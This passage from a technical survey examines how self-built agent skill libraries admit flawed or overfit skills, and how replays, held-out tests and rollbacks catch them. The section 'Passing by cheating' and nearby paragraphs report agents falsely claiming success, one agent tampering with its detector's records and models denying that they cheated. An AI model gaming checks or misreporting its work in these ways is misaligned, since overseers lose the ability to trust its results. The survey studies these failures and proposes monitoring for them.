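| 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the two pass rates stay fixed as the share of correct candidates changes, but the previous table suggests that they shift somewhat. The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because their remaining mistakes are harder to find. A better agent may therefore improve pass precision by less than the formula predicts.

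The accuracy of rejections also depends on how many candidates are correct to begin with. If 80 of 100 candidates were correct, this check would reject about 12 flawed ones and 8 correct ones, so only 60% of its rejections would be right. The 92.65% figure comes from agents whose first solutions were wrong about two thirds of the time.

The pass rate of correct candidates divided by that of flawed ones gives a ratio for comparing checks on different agents. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3. Multiplying the odds that a candidate is correct by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, so even odds become 2.3 to 1, or a 70% chance. For OpenSkill's verifier the ratio is only 1.4. If half the candidates are correct and the builder wants 95% of the admitted skills to be correct, the ratio has to be 19, so a check that passes 90% of correct candidates must pass fewer than 5% of flawed ones.

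### Repeated attempts

So far each candidate has had one chance. If a flawed candidate has a 39% chance of passing each time and gets four attempts, as in VOYAGER, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.61⁴ = 0.86.

A correct candidate would almost certainly pass within four attempts. With 50 correct and 50 flawed candidates, the library would receive all 50 correct skills and 43 flawed ones, a pass precision of 54%, compared with 70% for a single attempt.

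This calculation assumes that the candidate stays flawed, that the four verdicts are independent, and that the chance of passing doesn't change. Each assumption can fail:

- If the same tests run again on unchanged code, the verdict will normally be the same, so the chance stays at 39%. Independence is more plausible when a critic gives a fresh opinion or a model writes new tests each time.
- If the agent revises the skill to satisfy the particular tests that failed, the chance of passing may rise with each attempt.
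- If the agent repairs the real fault, the candidate is no longer flawed, and admitting it is correct.

Retries are worthwhile because agents can repair some flawed skills. Suppose the agents' average repair rate of 49% applied to skills. Of the 50 flawed candidates, about 20 would pass at once, agents would correctly repair 15, and 15 would stay flawed. If all 100 candidates eventually passed, the library would hold 65 correct skills and 35 flawed ones. Without retries, it would hold 45 correct and 20 flawed. In this example, retries add 20 correct skills and 15 flawed ones, but a count of admitted skills doesn't distinguish between them.

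A check based on a statistical test can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each new attempt. When Chettupalli and Dingari did this, the chance that a useless skill would pass within twenty submissions fell from 42.4% to 2.4%. But stronger evidence takes more runs. With the 18 comparisons per skill available from SkillsBench, a version of their test that also controlled errors across the library admitted an average of 2.4 of 87 skills. An ordinary set of pass-or-fail tests has no evidence threshold to raise, so its builder has to limit the number of attempts or change the tests. With either kind of check, the audit should report false accepts separately for first attempts and retries.

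### Results from newer models

Later models write much better code, but a pass on their own tests can still be very weak evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in stages. Each agent built on its own earlier code, and hidden tests graded every stage without the agent seeing the result.

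When an agent's last test run in a stage passed, the new behavior was correct 52.7% of the time, about two points above the 50.4% rate over all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the new behavior was correct in 68.6% of stages that ended on a passing test and 68.1% of those that ended on a failing test.

Whether the previous stage was correct mattered far more. A stage ending on a passing test was correct 71.3% of the time after a correct stage and 24.5% of the time after a faulty one. For a skill library, this suggests that a new skill's own tests may be a weaker sign of whether it is correct than the quality of the older skills it calls.

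Among stages where the agent's tests covered every stated requirement, only 54.9% were correct. As with OpenSkill, a test could address the right requirement but have the wrong expected result. In 34 of 60 such cases sampled, the correct behavior was explicit in the specification.

The ratio of pass rates gives a way to compare these studies:

| Source | What the check judged | Correct work that passed | Flawed work that passed | Ratio |
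|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, average | First complete solution | 90% | 39% | 2.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | Output after repairs | 80% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, all agents | Code at the end of a stage | 77% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Solutions prepared by researchers | 67% | 5% | 12 |

(The percentages for *FeatureArc* follow from its published totals.)

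The timing of the measurement probably explains much of the difference among the first three rows. The ten command-line agents were judged on their first complete solution, before any repair. By the end of a stage, an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests can detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones its tests miss. When an admission check allows retries, its final result also comes after repairs, so the second and third rows better indicate what enters a library.

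The last row is very different from the others. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models a task and its environment, and asked each to write a program that would accept any correct solution and reject any wrong one. They ran these programs on 4,993 prepared solutions. Every model's programs were worse at accepting correct solutions (21% to 70% accepted) than at rejecting wrong ones (79% to 96% rejected).

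This doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra has solved the problem of false accepts. The researchers made the wrong solutions on purpose, and no agent had kept revising them until they passed the program being tested. Many of the programs also had a false-accept rate of zero only because they rejected every solution, right or wrong, which makes them useless. In separate batches of GPT-6 Astra's programs, 68 to 75 of 222 did this, and they caused more than 93% of the false rejects.

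One agent's checking program had to identify office products in a shop's order, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. Other agents tested their programs only on solutions that fitted the programs' own mistaken assumptions, or stopped before any correct solution had passed. A builder can catch most of these faults by running the check on a solution known to be correct, and then on a second correct solution that takes a different approach.

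Agents that don't run a proper check do worse. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the agents often already had evidence that they had failed.

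Requiring a check can help a great deal in some settings. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that make computer-aided designs. Without a required check, the agents said they were done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64.1% of those claims were correct. With a required check, the success rate rose to 77.6%, and the agents almost stopped silently presenting failed work as finished. The study used only 13 tasks, but it shows that self-checking can work better than the poor results elsewhere suggest.

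### Audits of stored libraries

No published study appears to have run hidden tests on each code function that an agent admitted to its own library and reported how many functions were flawed. The closest audits lack either the hidden tests or the admission decision.

Some studies examine only the text of a skill. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked 138,133 public SKILL.md files against the official format and its recommended practices, and found at least one defect in 91.8%. Many such defects make a skill harder to find or reuse without making its procedure wrong. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* reports two checks of 145 real skills, neither of which ran them. 94.5% of the skills passed a check of their structure and 86.2% passed a judge model's review, but the two sets of scores were barely correlated (0.14).

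*SkillSpec* (2026) comes closer to measuring correctness. It compares what a skill is supposed to do with its instructions and code, and people then review the suspected defects. The reviewers confirmed 763 defects in 239 published skills, and 30 of those skills accounted for 41.7% of the defects. Skills with scripts had more defects than those with only text. So flawed skills do reach public collections. But these skills didn't come from one agent's admission check, so the study doesn't give a false-accept rate.

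Other studies examine self-built libraries but don't measure how often flawed skills pass. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) examined 909 skills that an agent had stored using VOYAGER's method. When shown only the newest 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 skills, the agent never did better than with no library at all. The experiment can't determine whether the skills were wrong or correct but unhelpful. *GRASP* (2026) compared 106 learned libraries with the answers to hidden tasks to look for leaked answers rather than faulty skills, and found no leaks that mattered.

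*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) had agents write tools for 15 tasks, then graded them with 124 unit tests that the agents never saw. A tool counted as correct only if it passed every test on all of its example inputs. The owner of a skill library could test a random sample of 100 stored functions the same way, with people writing the tests from each function's description. The share that failed would estimate how much of the library is flawed. The owner could estimate the false-accept rate only if the system had also kept the candidates it rejected, which takes little more than disk space.

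## Skills that fit the check but fail on new tasks

Most audits grade a skill on the task it came from, so they miss overfit skills. Skills usually overfit because the agent wrote the procedure from one example, which doesn't show which details will change, and not because the agent cheated.

### How a skill becomes overfit

Suppose that on 31 March 2026 a user asks the office agent how much customers owe on overdue invoices. The agent finds the right total and saves this skill:

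```python
def overdue_total(invoices):
    """Return the amount customers owe on overdue invoices."""
    return sum(inv["amount"] for inv in invoices
               if inv["due"] < "2026-03-31" and inv["paid"] == 0)
```

It works on the March file, where customers had paid each invoice either in full or not at all. On 30 June, the agent uses it on two other invoices:

```python
june = [
    {"amount": 500, "paid": 100, "due": "2026-03-20"},
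    {"amount": 300, "paid": 0,   "due": "2026-05-15"},
]
overdue_total(june)   # returns 0, but the customers owe 700
```

The function skips the first invoice because the customer has paid part of it, and the second because it fell due after 31 March. A more general version takes the date as an input and subtracts whatever the customer has paid:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    """Return the amount customers owe on invoices due before `today`."""
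    return sum(inv["amount"] - inv["paid"] for inv in invoices
               if inv["due"] < today)

overdue_total(june, "2026-06-30")   # returns 700
```

The function still gives the right total for the March file when it is passed the March date. But an overpaid invoice would wrongly lower the total, and any older skill that calls the function without a date will now crash.

The date in the first version is a literal value the agent copied from the source task. The condition `paid == 0` is a precondition that happened to hold in March. Skills can also depend on where things are, such as a file in `reports/march/` or the third button on a web page. A missing file at least causes an error, but if the page is redesigned, the skill will click whatever button is now third.

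Repeated editing against the same tests makes overfitting worse, partly because the skill fills up with repairs for those tests. Picking the best-scoring version also rewards luck. If ten versions are equally good and each has an independent 50% chance of solving any task, the highest score on a set of 20 tasks will average about 67%. This may partly explain why OpenSkill's scores fell when it could make more than three rounds of repairs.

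### How much of the improvement carries over

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) measured overfitting in six existing methods for writing skills. Five revise a skill after practice on training tasks, and the sixth writes it once. All six used the same agent and the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, with at most 20 rounds of revision.

The six benchmarks covered spreadsheet editing, bug fixing, clinicians' health questions, scientific visualization, and R programs for clinical trials and for bioinformatics. Most had 40 training tasks and 20 validation tasks, which were used to select each method's final version. Each benchmark also had 17 to 40 test tasks, which stayed locked until all the final versions had been selected.

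The researchers measured each skill's gain over an agent with no skill, then subtracted the training gain from the test gain to get what they call *retention*. On spreadsheets, for example, EvoSkill gained 17.5 points in training and 2.5 on the test, so its retention was −15.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 scored below the agent with no skill.

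The five successes are less impressive than they sound, because three were on the health questions and the other two had gained only 2.5 and 0.4 points in training. On spreadsheets and bug fixing, none of the 12 skills kept its whole gain. The six spreadsheet skills gained an average of 13.8 points in training but 4.6 on the test, about a third as much.

The methods also differ in how they decide whether to keep a change. These are their scores on the spreadsheet tasks, along with those of a new method, GSO, which the same paper introduces:

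| Method | What decides whether a change stays | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | – | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| One-shot skill | Nothing, since the skill never changes | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| SkillGen | Tasks repaired minus tasks broken, then a final gate | 55.0% | 32.5% |
| Trace2Skill | Removal of duplicate and conflicting lessons | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| SkillOpt | A strict check on validation tasks | 67.5% | 40.0% |
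| EvoSkill | A place among a fixed number of versions, ranked on validation tasks | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| GEPA | No other version doing at least as well on every count and better on one | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| GSO | Repairing more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks | 55.0% | 60.0% |

SkillOpt, which uses a strict check, had the best test score among the existing methods, but it still lost half of its 25-point training gain. Twenty validation tasks are also too few to predict test performance reliably. The agent with the one-shot skill scored 20 points higher than the agent with no skill on validation, but only 5 points higher on the test.

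When the researchers read the skills that carried over badly, they found fixes for single tasks written as rules for every task. One skill assumed that every spreadsheet had the same column names and output file. In another case, SkillOpt changed an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one into an instruction to always create one. That edit raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. An earlier edit from the same run, which added general checks of the output, raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. Anyone choosing between the two by training score would have picked the harmful one. (The paper offers these as examples and doesn't count how common each fault is.)

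GSO (Generalizable Skill Optimization) stores a general guide to writing skills instead of finished skills. It uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards that skill afterward. On every benchmark's test tasks, it beat the strongest existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But unlike the other methods, GSO also checks its output and may retry once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from writing a new skill for each task. With this approach, a builder can run an admission check on the guide in advance, but not on each skill written from it.

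### Whether a judge can spot an overfit skill by reading it

Piao and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the finished skills without seeing any results. It rated each skill on how general and clear it was, whether it stated when its rules applied, whether an agent could act on it, and how it dealt with failures. Generality counted for 30% of the score.

The researchers then compared every pair of skills from the same benchmark. In 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%, the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score. Of the other 18 pairs, the higher-rated skill had the lower test score in 8, and the two skills tied on the test in 10.

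Including GSO makes this figure higher than it would be for ordinary skills. GSO was the best method on every benchmark and appears in 36 of the pairs. If the judge got all 36 right, it was right on only 80% of the rest. On spreadsheets, the judge rated GSO's guide highest but ordered only 7 of the 15 pairs of existing methods correctly, no better than chance.

The judge was also much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual change in test score across 21 spreadsheet edits, and about zero across 24 edits from the R benchmarks. It predicted that both of SkillOpt's edits would do harm, including the one that raised the test score by 10 points.

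An admission check usually decides on one new skill or one revision, which is closer to the second experiment than the first. A judge that reads skills could help choose which ones in a large library to test first, but its rating isn't strong enough evidence to admit a skill.

### What rewriting without feedback removes

When a skill is overfit because it contains too many specific details, asking a model to make it more general can easily remove the details that made it useful.

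In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills thirty times in a row. In each round, the model was given the current skill and a one-sentence topic, and was told to find problems and improve the skill. It had no tasks to test the skill on and got no feedback on its changes. An agent built on the same model then used the rewritten skill.

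On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. The final skills did no better than having no skill on LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, and slightly worse on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations (78.7% against 81.1%). One model ran all of SkillsBench sixteen times and did worse with the rewritten skills every time, so the fall wasn't an accident of single runs.

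To find out what the rewrites had lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills of its own from the topic alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and had a judge model look for each item in the ten skills and in the rewrites. After thirty rounds, the rewrites still had 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills, but only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of them. The models had therefore lost most of what only the expert had supplied.

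The researchers then put lost items back into the final versions. The table gives average pass rates:

| Benchmark | Expert's original | After 30 rewrites | With expert-only items restored | With other lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% |

This is good evidence that losing the expert-only items caused much of the decline. Having a different model do the rewriting probably wouldn't prevent it, because models tend to lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items missing from one model's own skills were also missing from another's.

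The study started from good skills, and a rewrite can do less harm to a poor one. But an agent's own skill can also contain facts the model wouldn't have known, such as that a supplier's website rejects dates in the American format, and a rewrite could remove those too.

The harmful details in Piao and colleagues' study can look identical to the valuable ones in this study. For example, a column name in a skill might be specific to one file or a convention that every file in the company follows. A model that only reads the skill cannot tell which, so any rewrite meant to generalise a skill needs testing on other tasks.

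Guo and colleagues had more success leaving the text unchanged. They marked the items that the model wouldn't have written itself and added an instruction for the agent to follow them closely. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate by an average of 4.8 points.

### Stronger and weaker models

Models differ in how well they turn experience into reusable skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After each task, the agent received feedback and could add or revise skills.

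GPT-4o, the weakest of the three, built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. The researchers conclude that it kept storing task-specific skills instead of merging related ones. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but an agent might also leave a good skill unused because it failed to find it. The comparison covers only two models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

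Stronger models didn't always gain more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score when starting each task fresh, but experience raised its score by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.077 for GPT-4o.

Most of the gain may have come from access to earlier tasks and feedback rather than from the skills. In three of the fields, the researchers also tested the two stronger models with that history in context but without the ability to write skills. The average score was 0.585, compared with 0.582 with a skill library and 0.469 from a fresh start. A builder who compares a library only with a fresh start could therefore credit the skills with improvements that came from the feedback.

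The agents did better with a skill library than without one on questions with one exact answer in five of six comparisons, and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, they did worse with the library in five of six. The researchers suggest that skills can tie an agent too closely to its earlier solutions. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, with learned skills helping most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and sometimes doing harm on open-ended ones. Checks for open-ended skills therefore need more varied test tasks, even though open-ended tasks are the hardest to grade.

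### Passing by cheating

An overfit skill passes a check that worked as intended, whereas an agent cheats when it alters or bypasses the check, so that a pass no longer shows that the skill did anything. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a skill that contains the expected answer to one of its own tests. The agent may have copied the answer carelessly or put it there to get a pass, but the skill is useless either way.

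Held-out tasks are good at exposing overfitting but can miss cheating. If the agent can also interfere with the check on those tasks, the skill will pass them too, and its held-out score will match its original score.

In an early case, described in 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program, from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. They measured its progress with an automatic detector. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the records the detector relied on, against explicit instructions. The researchers could trace this because they had kept a history of the agent's changes to its own code.

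Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The vendor is a poor guide to a model's rate, because two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

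These figures don't show how often an agent would tamper with an admission check, because Gray Swan also counts other improper shortcuts, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team still needed. Even so, a builder whose agent uses a model near the top of that range should assume that some passes are false.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, only 45 of which involve test tampering. The reports are unverified, and a model sorted them into categories. They include only what users noticed, and successful tampering is easy to miss.

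Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

### Signs that a program can monitor

Each of these problems leaves different evidence, and ordinary software can collect most of it:

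| Problem | Sign | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Details copied from the source task | The skill contains that task's dates, names or file paths | Matches between the skill's text and the source task |
| Edits that fit only the check | The check score rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls | Both scores after every edit |
| Useful details lost in a rewrite | Exact commands, limits or exceptions disappear | Differences between the old and new text |
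| Narrow, fragmented skills | The library grows, but agents rarely use the new skills | The number of skills and how often agents load each one |
| Tampering with the check | Test files or grading code change during a run | A hash of each file (a short code computed from its contents) before and after the run |
| Evading the check | The log lacks work that the result would have required | Required steps in the log, and a model's review of the rest |

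A skill may score lower on held-out tasks than on its check simply because the held-out tasks are harder, so the drop has to be compared with that of an agent with no skill. In Piao and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment, EvoSkill's score fell by 30 points from training to test, but the score of the agent with no skill fell by 15 on the same tasks, so only the other 15 points count against the skill.

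Text matches and deleted details are reasons to examine a skill more closely, not to reject it automatically. The date in `overdue_total` was a mistake, but a tax rate copied from the same task might be correct for every invoice the company sends.

Changes to test files are much clearer evidence, since an agent writing a skill has no reason to edit the tests used to check it. It is better still to keep the tests and grading code where the agent can't write to them, and to run the final check in a fresh environment. The hash is then needed only to confirm that the protection worked.

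Evasion is the hardest to monitor because every file may be intact. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to use transcript-analysis tools and to look for cheating. A fixed rule can confirm that a required command ran, but a model often has to read the log to judge whether the agent did the work. That model is a critic and needs the same screening as any other critic.

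## Replaying a candidate on held-out tasks and removing it later

A *replay*, also called an A-B test, is a stronger check than a test on the original task. The agent attempts each held-out task several times with its current library and several times with the candidate added, and the check compares the two success rates.

Suppose the held-out tasks ask the office agent for totals from sales files of different lengths. Without `total_sales`, the agent writes new code each time and gets 80% of the totals right. With the skill, it calls a function that ignores every row after the twelfth, and its success rate falls to 30%. That drop is enough to reject the skill without finding the faulty line.

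The tasks have to give the agent a reason to use the skill. If only one of 14 held-out tasks involves a sales file, that 50-point fall lowers the average by less than 4 points. If none does, the skill passes without a real test. A builder should therefore include several tasks that match the candidate's description and a few where the agent might retrieve the skill by mistake.

The comparison can also give a skill too much credit. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) identifies three SkillsBench tasks in which the skill supplied a grading rule or definition that the task description left out. One task asked for spreadsheet formulas, but the grader read only stored results. Of two workbooks with identical formulas, the one with stored results passed all six tests and the other passed three. These three tasks made up 4% of the comparisons but 17% of the total gain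 from skills. The remedy is for the task description to state every rule the grader enforces.

### Testing skills together

Two skills that each work alone can fail when the agent has both. Suppose one skill converts invoices from dollars to euros when the agent saves them, and another does so when the agent reads them. Either skill alone gives the right amount, but with both, the agent converts twice. At a rate of 0.9 euros per dollar, a $100 invoice becomes €81 instead of €90.

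Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 15 candidates have 32,768 combinations. A *greedy* search needs far fewer tests. It starts with the candidate that raises the success rate most, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining candidate helps most, and stops when no addition helps. In the example, it would keep one currency skill and leave out the other. But because it adds one skill at a time, it can miss two skills that help only together, such as one that exports a report in a special format and one that reads that format.

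### How Verifier-as-Gatekeeper works

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, combine both kinds of test in a system called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. A model writes short instruction skills from the agent's runs, and each new skill stays hidden from the agent until it has passed four checks:

1. A program confirms that the skill has the required fields.
2. The agent does 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, which passes if the success rate with it is no worse.
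3. A model reads the skill once, looking for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. A greedy search over the survivors, at most 15 per round, keeps a skill only if adding it raises the joint success rate on the same 14 tasks, averaged over three runs.

The agent's prompt then includes every skill that passed all four checks. The second check requires only that a skill not make results worse, because the measurement is noisy and a skill that does nothing alone might still help in combination with others.

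The paper describes the replay as needing no calls to a language model, but the agent that does the tasks runs on one. A run with the gated library used roughly 0.8 to 0.9 million tokens, so 42 runs with one candidate (14 tasks, three times each) would take about 35 million. The joint search may also need more than the 14 extra replays per round that the paper allows for. Fourteen replays are enough for one pass through 15 candidates, but searching again for the best addition at every step could take up to 105.

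### What happened over five rounds

Shang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2, a set of automatically graded command-line tasks, into 50 tasks for learning, 14 for the checks and 25 for a final test. In each round, the agent attempted the 50 learning tasks, and the model wrote new skills from those runs. A version without the checks admitted every skill. For comparison, an agent with three general hand-written skills and no learning solved 46% of the learning tasks.

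| Round | Ungated score | Ungated skills | Gated score | Gated skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated agent lost most of its gain after round 3, while the gated agent improved every round and finished 10 points above the ungated agent's best score. The researchers attribute this to flawed skills, which mislead the agent directly and also influence new skills, because the model sees the old skills when it writes new ones. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also found in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that agents often lose earlier abilities as they adapt to new tasks, so some decline is plausible.

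However, these scores come from the same 50 tasks as the skills, so they partly measure how well the library records solutions to those tasks. On the 25 test tasks, the gated library raised the score from 32% to 44%, or from 8 tasks to 11. Four other models gained two to four tasks each from the same library. The main results don't include an overall test score for the ungated library, so this test can't show that gating beats admitting everything.

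On a second benchmark, of 200 short exercises in writing shell commands, the agent scored 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The gap between the two libraries is only seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Even after its decline, the ungated library scored 8 points above the hand-written skills. The researchers suggest that short tasks use few skills and so leave less room for harm.

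On the learning tasks, the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide, and the researchers rely on the shape of the two curves instead. Five different scores can come in 120 orders, all equally likely by chance. Only one of those orders rises every round, so the steady improvement with gating is quite convincing on these tasks. But 14 of them, or 12%, rise to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fall, so the collapse without gating is much less convincing.

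Library size is another possible explanation. Both agents had their whole library in the prompt, and 179 skills might distract a model even if every one were correct. Testing 37 skills drawn at random from the ungated library would separate the effect of size from that of quality, but none of the paper's configurations does this.

### Which of the four checks mattered

The researchers also removed one check at a time and compared the scores after round 5:

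| Check removed | Score | Skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37 | – |
| Replay on held-out tasks | 62% | 45 | −10 points |
| Joint selection | 64% | 58 | −8 points |
| Model review | 68% | 40 | −4 points |
| Format check | 70% | 37 | −2 points |

The order makes sense, since replay is the only one of the three individual checks that measures how a skill affects the agent's work. But with 50 tasks, 2 points is a single task, and the most and least useful checks differ by only four tasks. These results are a reason to try replay and joint selection first, though they don't establish how much each one helps.

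Shang and colleagues also conclude that the checks catch largely different bad skills. The reported results are scores and library sizes, which can't show this. A log of every rejection and the check responsible would show directly whether they do, and would take almost no effort to keep.

### How many runs a replay needs

The "no worse" rule compares 42 runs with the skill and 42 without. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time without the skill and that the runs are independent. A candidate would then pass with these probabilities:

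| True effect of the skill | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20 points worse | 4% |
| 10 points worse | 21% |
| 5 points worse | 36% |
| No effect | 54% |
| 5 points better | 72% |
| 10 points better | 85% |

A replay of this size is therefore good at catching very harmful skills but often admits mildly harmful ones. A skill that lowers the score by five points passes more than a third of the time, and a skill that raises it by five points fails more than a quarter of the time.

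Now suppose the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a skill that has no effect. These choices correspond to the values 0.842 and 1.645 from the normal distribution, and the number of runs needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,230.

With 14 tasks, that means running each task 88 times with the skill and 88 without it. At the rate of token use above, each arm would use about a billion tokens per candidate. Detecting a ten-point loss takes about 300 runs per arm, and detecting a 20-point loss takes about 70, so a builder should decide in advance how large a loss is worth detecting.

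The number of runs needed depends on the tasks, because results vary most when the agent succeeds on a task about half the time. If it succeeded 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, about 440 runs per arm would be enough. But an outage that spoils several runs in one arm makes the comparison less reliable than the formula implies.

Repeating the runs also can't make 14 tasks representative. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well a skill's gain on one task predicted its gain on another, and found a reliability of only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. They also estimated error rates for a related decision, whether a model can manage without a skill. Three tasks run once each gave the wrong answer for 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for one task run three times and 15.2% for one task run nine times. If new tasks don't take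 much work to write, adding them is a better use of the budget than repeating runs.

The same problem affects published lists of harmful skills. SkillsBench has at most three runs per arm for each combination of model and agent software. Zhang and Long estimate that, even with 18 such combinations pooled, a skill would have to lower performance by about 24 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. They found significant gains on 30 of 83 tasks and no significant loss on any. Some of the skills probably do harm, but we can't tell which from these data.

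### Selecting lucky scores

A greedy search can also admit a skill because of a lucky score, just as picking the best-scoring version of a skill can. Suppose that all 15 candidates have no effect and that each gets 42 independent runs. The luckiest would still score about 13 points above its true rate on average. About nine times in ten, at least one would beat the agent without a candidate, and the search would admit a useless skill. Its lucky score would raise the score that the next addition has to beat, which limits how many more are admitted. But Verifier-as-Gatekeeper uses the same 14 tasks for both tests in every round, so later candidates get more chances to score well on those tasks by luck.

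Zhang and Long show that such luck can look like a real gain. They tested a rule that skips a skill whenever the agent has already scored at least 80% without it. On recorded runs, the rule seemed to gain 2.7 points over always using the skill. They then shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels within each set of runs, which removes any real effect, and the rule still seemed to gain 3.5 points. On runs that weren't used to decide whether to skip the skill, it gained nothing.

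The apparent gain comes from using the same runs both to decide whether to skip the skill and to score the result. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success with or without the skill. It succeeds in all three runs without the skill 34% of the time. The rule then skips the skill and records a score of 100%, although the agent's true rate is still 70%. On average, this produces an apparent improvement of about 10 points from a skill that makes no difference.

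The same thing happens when people look for harmful skills. The comparisons that seemed to show a loss averaged −56 points on the runs used to pick them and −7 on separate runs, so the average loss was real but much smaller than it first appeared.

After the search has chosen a set of skills, the builder should measure that set on a second group of held-out tasks that the search never used. The builder can also shuffle the labels and run the whole selection again. If the results still show an improvement, it comes from the selection method rather than the skills.

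### Deleting a bad skill and its descendants

Even a large replay will admit some harmful skills, so it matters whether deleting them later undoes the damage. Shang and colleagues tested this on the ungated library, whose score had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points. Also deleting the skills derived from those eight raised the total recovery to 6.7 points, a little over half of the loss.

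In one case, the model wrote a skill in round 3 for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. In the next round, while it could see that skill, it wrote two more, one for merging branches and one for rebasing them. After the researchers deleted the first skill, the other two stayed in the library, and the agent kept failing four of the seven Git tasks in the test set.

The degradation is reversible, contrary to the paper's conclusion that "no post-hoc operation can restore the pre-degradation state". The model's weights never changed during the experiment. Only the library got worse, and it is a collection of text files. Restoring a copy saved after round 3 would bring back the library that scored 62%, though the agent would lose any useful skills it had added since then.

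The recoveries are also small, since 1.7 points is less than one task in 50 and 6.7 points is just over three. The peak was the highest of five noisy scores, so it probably included some luck, and part of the 12.3-point loss may not have been real. The experiment modestly supports the narrower claim that deleting a bad skill isn't enough when later skills repeat its advice.

How much this matters depends on the kind of skill. If `commission` calls `total_sales`, correcting `total_sales` corrects both. But if a model has copied the advice "add the first twelve rows" into another instruction package, somebody has to find and correct the copy.

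*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) automatically restores the library from the best round so far after five consecutive rounds score more than 10 points below it on held-out tasks. Waiting for five rounds is sensible because, with 40 tasks run once each, a single 10-point drop can easily be chance. The best score from many rounds also tends to be a lucky one, so it is worth rerunning a backup before relying on its recorded score.

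### Removing skills by their record

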